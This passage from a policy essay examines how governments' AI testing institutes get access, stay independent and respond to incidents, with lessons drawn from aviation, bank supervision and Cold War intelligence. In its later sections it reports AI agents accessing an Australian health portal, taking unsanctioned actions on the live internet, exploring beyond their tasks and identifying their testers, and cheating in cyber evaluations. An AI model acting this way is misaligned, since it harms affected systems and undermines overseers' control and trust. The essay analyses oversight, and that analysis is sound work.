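But if ministers never say which labs have given access, a lab can refuse without the public finding out. Narayan did name companies and models when it suited ministers, in July, when they were defending the voluntary system, and in October, when they were reassuring people about Britain's access.

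Most of the commercial argument for secrecy no longer applies once a model is on sale. The government could then publish the model's name, the test dates and the testers' level of access without revealing much that a competitor could use. Labs often publish some of this themselves. Outsiders would at least know which companies had cooperated and which models the government had not examined. Details of an unfixed weakness could stay secret for longer.

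Publishing can also protect an institute from its own government, because a minister can't easily suppress a finding that is already public. So far, publishing does not seem to have made UK AISI lose access to models. When labs reportedly withheld models in September, they were responding to a White House request.

### Credits, access and jobs

In October 2026 the British government announced a new AI laboratory, calling it the first of its kind in the world. Narayan said it would track threats ranging from cyberattacks to biological risks, though other accounts have described it more narrowly as a biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support it with £200 million in credits for using their models, according to the Polish news report *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, from TVN24. Nobody had announced the terms of the credits when TVN24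 reported the plan.

The £200 million in credits is about three times UK AISI's annual budget before the October increase. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that, because the companies pay only for the computing and not the full price a customer would pay. The credits are separate from the extra public money for UK AISI, so the government has not made its main testing body dependent on the companies in the same way.

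How much the credits matter depends on the terms. The companies have little to gain from influencing the results if the laboratory uses their models to design better defences against a virus. But if it also judges whether those models are dangerous, its managers may worry that a harsh report would lose them the credits. Free use of two companies' models could also lead researchers to build their tools around those models and pay less attention to Google's. AI safety work has involved such support before, when METR accepted free model use from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

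Labs get more influence from controlling access than from providing credits. A government can replace the credits with money, but only the lab can give it early access to a model. American car safety regulators don't need the manufacturer's goodwill, because they can crash-test cars from ordinary dealers. AI evaluators can similarly test a model once it is on sale, but they have to ask the lab for access to models that it hasn't yet released or never sells.

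UK AISI and CAISI have hired senior researchers from the labs, and some officials have left to work for the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf. Neither case shows that anyone favoured a lab while in office, but such moves may lead other officials to see the labs as future employers.

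The prospect of a job at a lab may affect a technical evaluator less than it affects a director. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI could impress the company by breaking its newest safeguard. A director who negotiates access and decides what to publish has more ways to please a lab by being lenient.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

American aviation regulators have relied on experts from the industry for much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised about 1,500 employees who did this work. Boeing paid those employees and managed their careers.

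In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. A 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a result he considered catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who replied had perceived possible "undue pressure".

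The FAA's lack of knowledge made this worse. Key FAA certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. An international review in 2019 found that the FAA office supervising Boeing had too few experienced specialists. In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation as an effective system.

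Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf and provide them with FAA advisers. The law also forbids managers to interfere with their work and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish people through pay and layoffs. This suggests that rules against interference are not enough while the company still controls these employees' careers.

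Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has part of this weakness, because the lab pays the firm that assesses it, though Accenture's staff are not Anthropic employees. Unlike the FAA, which could refuse to certify a Boeing aircraft, neither Accenture nor CAISI can stop the release of a model.

### Bank examiners who worked inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid its own supervisors but posted them inside the big banks they supervised. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why the supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed and wrote his report in 2009, but it stayed private until 2011.

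Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and did not follow up problems forcefully. One manager said he had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Examiners needed information from the banks and worried that they would get less of it if they were confrontational. An AI evaluator who works inside a lab could easily have the same worry.

The New York Fed's culture was also to blame. Staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened warnings before they reached the top. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

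That advice proved hard to follow. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with banking experience, in late 2011, posted her to Goldman Sachs, and fired her about seven months later. She said her superiors had wanted her to soften a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that it fired her for this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. Journalists published her secret recordings in 2014, which led to a Senate hearing.

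The Federal Reserve gave its board in Washington more control over the supervision of the largest banks, so examiners inside one bank had less power to settle matters alone. It also relied more on reviews that compare several banks. Senior examiners already had to wait a year before working for a bank they had supervised. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended that rule to more of its staff, after a New York Fed employee leaked confidential information to a former colleague at Goldman.

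These changes did not end supervisors' reluctance to act. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. A different regional office supervised that bank, so the New York Fed's habits can't be the whole explanation.

### Safeguards for AI evaluators

A government can require its evaluators to sell their shares in labs and stay out of decisions about a recent employer. Ian Hogarth and Burns both gave up valuable holdings, so the first requirement is realistic for at least some people. Keeping evaluators out of decisions about a recent employer is harder because there are so few leading labs, and an institute may need its former Anthropic researchers most when Anthropic releases a model. The institute could let them explain how the lab works while colleagues from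 other employers run the tests and write the conclusions, but only if it hires from several places.

Waiting periods after government service are more doubtful. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was tough. This suggests that strict enforcement makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable, and it doesn't fit the idea that banks mainly reward leniency. A long ban on working for any lab would also put off researchers who plan to stay in government for only two years. A narrower rule could stop former officials from dealing with their old institute on a lab's behalf, and require current staff to report job discussions with a lab and withdraw from work on it.

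The evidence is better for changing who chooses and pays an auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each company. The federation says AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by firms they select. That is too strong, since UK AISI and CAISI also test models, but companies do select the firms that conduct most outside audits.

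A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested much of this idea on factories. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. It also relied on repeating measurements, which is harder to do with judgements about a lab's internal safeguards.

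The federation's fees would be voluntary, which is a serious weakness because a lab that wants a friendly auditor could stay out. The draft Great American AI Act would fix this by making audits compulsory. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an aide to one of the drafters said a later version would force companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. If auditors' advice became binding, labs would have much more reason to seek a lenient auditor, so how auditors are assigned would matter even more.

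None of these measures protects the experts from the government. The obvious remedy for what happened to Burns is to give CAISI's director a fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, though this might give little protection under American law. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the work. But its clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president could put pressure on whoever assigns the auditors.

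A law could instead set a deadline for publishing results. For example, it could require CAISI to publish a summary within 60 days of a model's release, with the dates, the access level and the main findings, and to give Congress a classified version of anything it left out. Officials could still remove details that would help an attacker, but they would find it harder to stop the reports quietly because everyone would know when the next one was due. The law would not protect a director's job, and an administration could still ignore the deadline, as agencies often do with reports they owe to Congress. Even so, the staff would have a legal reason to refuse an order to stay silent.

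## Can the expertise keep up with events?

Even skilled and independent experts are of little use to a government if events overtake their work. After a surprise, the explanation critics usually give is that the experts missed it. It may also be that the experts warned officials who took no notice, or that officials believed the warning but could not act in time.

Better training and access may help when experts fail to forecast an event, but they do nothing when ministers ignore a warning. In that case, the government's testers need a more direct route to the people who decide. If the government listens but acts too slowly, it needs money, legal powers and agreed plans in place before the event. The public can rarely tell at the time which of these failures occurred, so a government can easily spend money on the wrong remedy.

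### Two Soviet surprises

In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb by mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was the earliest date even remotely possible. Soviet scientists tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the probable date and months before the earliest one. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, a CIA memorandum still gave the same dates.

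The CIA's analysts had very little evidence, with no satellites and no good source inside the Soviet project. They had to reason from an underestimate of how much uranium the Soviet Union could get and from how long each step had taken the Americans. They also didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb.

The people who had built the American bomb disagreed about how soon another country could build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the wartime research, wrote in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, which was about right. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. Working on a technology evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting how fast a rival will develop it.

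The government was much better at detection than at forecasting. The Air Force was flying regular patrols with filters that collected radioactive dust, partly because Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for monitoring in 1947. One of its planes picked up debris from the Soviet test on 3 September, five days after the explosion. Truman announced the test on 23 September, once scientists had confirmed it. Because the government had already funded this monitoring, it was able to find out that its forecast was wrong. Governments have no comparable way to detect a model that a lab uses only inside its own data centres.

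Whether specialists missed the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 is much more disputed. Stansfield Turner, who had run the CIA under President Carter, wrote that year of the "enormity" of its failure to forecast the scale of the crisis. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had suggested in 1979 that the country could break up in the 1980s, attacked the agency for overestimating the Soviet economy. Most university specialists had learned Russian and studied Moscow, and few knew much about Ukraine or the Baltic republics, where much of the pressure to leave the union came from.

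The agency's defenders point out that its analysts had reported slowing growth since the 1970s and serious instability by 1989. *The Soviet Cauldron*, an agency paper from April 1991, described an economy in breakdown and the risk that hardliners would try to seize power. The president's daily briefing of 17 August warned that hardliners were preparing to act, and the coup began the next day. The coup's failure broke the central government's authority. No secret file could have given the date of the Soviet collapse, because the date depended on decisions people in Moscow had not yet made.

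The estimates of the Soviet economy were a failure, but the analysts gave fair warning in the Soviet Union's last two years, and some officials listened. In 1989 Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, had Condoleezza Rice lead a small group to plan for a Soviet collapse. President Bush still hoped to keep Mikhail Gorbachev in power, and on 1 August 1991 he warned Ukraine's parliament against "suicidal nationalism". Ukrainians voted for independence four months later. Just before the union dissolved, Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Officials could plan for loose nuclear weapons without knowing when the collapse would come, and AI experts can likewise help officials prepare for a dangerous capability even if they can't predict when it will arrive.

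### How quickly a finding goes out of date

UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It measures part of models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. The strongest models released since then are improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

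If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. If a government takes 12 months to approve a budget or recruit a team, task length grows in that time by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

| Delay | Example | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A quick hire through the faster federal routes | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
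| 6 months | A slow hire through the same routes | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | One budget year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | A two-year spell in government | 8 times | 34 times |

The last row assumes that the trend continues for two years, which it may not. The institute's estimate fell by about 40% in three months, so an official who planned around the first figure would have been wrong by February.

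Tests become too easy at the same pace. Suppose a model can now complete tasks that take an expert 8 hours, and the hardest task in the test takes a 40-hour week. Models would be able to complete that task in about 19 months at the first rate and 11 at the second. The Institute for Progress's assumption that tests will last for many years looks unrealistic, at least for hacking. Longer tasks also take longer to build and check, because someone has to establish how long they take a human.

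The figures support only limited conclusions. The AI Security Institute calls its set of cyber tasks narrow, and a model that can finish an eight-hour exercise can't necessarily attack a defended network for eight hours. The institute has also found that the amount of computing it allows an agent changes both the score and the apparent speed of progress. In July 2026, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

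The institute also compared models whose weights anyone can download with closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once a closed model has a dangerous new skill, defenders may have only half a year to repair their systems before criminals can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

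Evaluators' skills age more slowly than their results, so the time between a test and a decision matters a great deal.

### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

The American government can act on a model within days, but it doesn't seem to have listened much to its own testers when it did. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in the summer of 2026. Transformer's account, based partly on Politico's reporting, describes who took part in the decision.

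Politico listed the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list included the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls. It did not include Chris Fall, who then ran CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the senior officials had become involved.

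The argument over reopening access went much the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms more favorable to the industry and closer to the views of David Sacks, the former AI czar. Transformer found that CAISI also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

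CAISI's results may have influenced the decision more than this suggests. They remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they were evidence for the block, evidence against it or inconclusive. An export control also affects trade and relations with allies, and in this case the administration was already in dispute with the company. Ministers and presidents are entitled to weigh these matters against a test result, and a civilian testing centre has no special knowledge of them.

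But if the test results had driven the decision, someone in this account would probably have relied on them when arguing for or against the block, and nobody is reported to have done so. A bigger budget would let CAISI test more models without changing who took part in the decision. The executive order that followed Mythos at least made testing part of a formal process, but it did not require officials to act on the centre's findings. It would cost less to require whoever blocks or approves a model to record what the tests found and explain any departure from them. The record could be classified and still go to the congressional intelligence committees.

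### How a warning reached Britain's prime minister

UK AISI has had more direct access to senior ministers. In August 2025 the government made Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, the prime minister's AI adviser as well. According to the *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. Someone in her position could explain a result to ministers the day it came in and answer their questions.

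Even so, the government was slow to make AI a priority. In May 2026, the institute published its finding that the growth in hacking ability had sped up. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI looked "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Burnham later admitted that others had to persuade him to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. In September, he told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported.

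Burnham's tone was very different on 30 November, when he read from a four-page warning to a committee of senior MPs. The AI Security Institute's directors had sent him the warning, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the day before. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

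The directors thought that using AI to build the next generation of models could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, according to a longer summary of their reasoning in the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. They cited Anthropic's figure that Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

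The directors also worried about research that was only partly automated. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors also warned that governments might learn late about models that labs use only internally.

The letter is a careful forecast, and in one respect a better one than the CIA's in 1948, because it lists what could prove it wrong. Progress might slow if computing power or training data runs short, or if models can't interpret ambiguous results. The letter also acknowledges that many of its figures came from the companies' internal assessments, which is a serious limitation. The institute depends largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI choose to measure and share about the subject that worries it most,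 and both companies sell the products they are measuring.

It is hard to say how much the letter changed Burnham's mind. In the week before he received it, an attack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and he told MPs that its speed and nature pointed to the use of AI tools. Reports of AI-assisted attacks in November had also outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. Tom Ough, whose UnHerd article The Week quoted, thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". That seems plausible, because politicians often take an expert warning seriously only when they have just seen something that fits it. The warning therefore has to be ready when the event comes.

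Burnham published the letter the same afternoon, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, according to 10 Downing Street. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

Leaders would sign that agreement in November 2027, a year after the letter. If the institute's February rate held, models would by then complete hacking tasks nearly six times as long. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the summit, The Straits Times reported. The institute planned to publish draft standards within weeks, covering how labs monitor their models and how open they are about automated research, but companies would be free to ignore them. The prime minister is now listening, and Britain's difficulty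 is giving him something he can do.

In Washington, a warning of this kind would reach a president who has already made up his mind. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. A leader who understands a warning and rejects it may be making a mistake, but the experts have done their job. The two countries differ in that anyone can read the British experts' letter and judge whether the prime minister's response is adequate, while CAISI's staff have not been able to publish theirs.

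### Incidents that governments heard about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't know until OpenAI told it in September, about three months later.

No amount of skill at Australia's AI institute would have closed that gap. The institute had signed its agreement with UK AISI only weeks before, and learning to run better evaluations doesn't help anyone find traces of a particular agent on a health website. The portal's security staff might have noticed the intrusion, but an automated visit doesn't show which company's model is behind it.

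The three months could include two delays, the time OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done and the time it took to tell the Australian government. A legal reporting deadline shortens only the second. The first depends on how closely a lab watches its own agents, and the European Commission has found that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. UK AISI has been working on this problem by attacking frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to see what they miss. This kind of testing may be more useful to Australia than another evaluation of a finished model.

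Existing reporting laws also send the information to the wrong place. Neither California's law nor the EU's gives Australia a right to hear about an intrusion into an Australian system. The British position was unclear. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of a Commons committee asked, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

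Britain's own institute was also unpleasantly surprised in late July, when agents it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. All 19 came from just 10 of the 122 runs, so an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If each action had come from a different run, that chance would have been about one in five.

The institute's researchers had published related warnings. In March they released a benchmark for whether agents could break out of the closed environments where testers run them. In April they reported that an agent in such an environment had identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed some of its research activities. These findings showed that agents would explore well beyond their assigned task, but the institute still ran the July tests with a live internet connection.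 The July agents therefore had no need to escape, so the earlier findings didn't predict what happened.

The institute then reacted faster than many public bodies would have. By 28 September it had built a simulation of the same kind of behaviour and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did it more often than the company's earlier models. On 1 October it described its new security measures and the work that remained, and three weeks later it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. But the institute was investigating itself. Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework also applies to government testers, so an outside body should examine any future incident of this kind.

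### New units and reporting rules

Britain may soon have such a body. The October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security. Separating investigation from testing makes sense because a test can take weeks, while an agent loose on a hospital's network requires a response that day. A team that evaluates new models would also have to stop its work every time something went wrong.

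The unit will need people who can trace an intrusion and people who understand how agents behave, but many of those who understand agents already work for UK AISI or a lab. A reserve of experts cleared in advance could help it through a large incident. The unit will also need the developer's logs and a legal power to demand them. Without that power, its investigators would have to work from whatever the company agreed to provide, much as the outsiders who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack did. If the agent ran on American servers, even a British legal power might not be enough, and the unit would need agreements with American agencies before the first emergency.

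The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fix part of the reporting problem by requiring essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty falls on the organisation under attack, which may not know that an agent was responsible. The bill wouldn't clearly oblige a lab to report that its own agent had attacked someone else. It also wouldn't initially cover government services such as the work and pensions ministry, although ministers have promised to review whether it should.

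The government could learn more about whether any of this works from drills than from a quiet year, since serious incidents are rare and some go unnoticed. A small team could arrange with a lab to release a harmless agent on a closed copy of a government network, without telling the monitoring staff or the new unit when. The team would then record how long it took someone to notice, the lab to tell the government, the unit to work out what the agent was doing, and an official with shutdown authority to use it. A long delay at any of these steps would show where to spend the next £40 million. Repeating the drill every few months with newer models would show whether the unit was getting faster as the agents improved.

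The government could publish how many real incidents it first heard about from the company responsible and how many from a victim or a newspaper. If companies were first to report a growing share of incidents, and did so within days, the reporting rules would probably be working. A fall in the total number of reports would be harder to interpret, because companies might have improved their safeguards or become less forthcoming.

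UK AISI could also make forecasts that others can score. Each quarter, it might state the probability that a model will complete a particular 40-hour hacking exercise within a year. When the year is up, the outcome counts as 1 if a model has done it and 0 if not, and the score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the institute would need to average well below that over many forecasts to show foresight. Hillenkoetter's 1948 estimate that the Soviet Union almost certainly would not test a bomb by the end of 1949 would have scored close to 1.

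A good score would still be of little use if nobody had decided what to do when a forecast came true. Ministers could agree in advance that when a model completes the 40-hour exercise, the National Cyber Security Centre will give hospitals and power companies priority help with repairs, and the Cabinet committee will meet within two days. They would then have a plan to start from when the result arrived. They could still change it, but they would have to do so openly.
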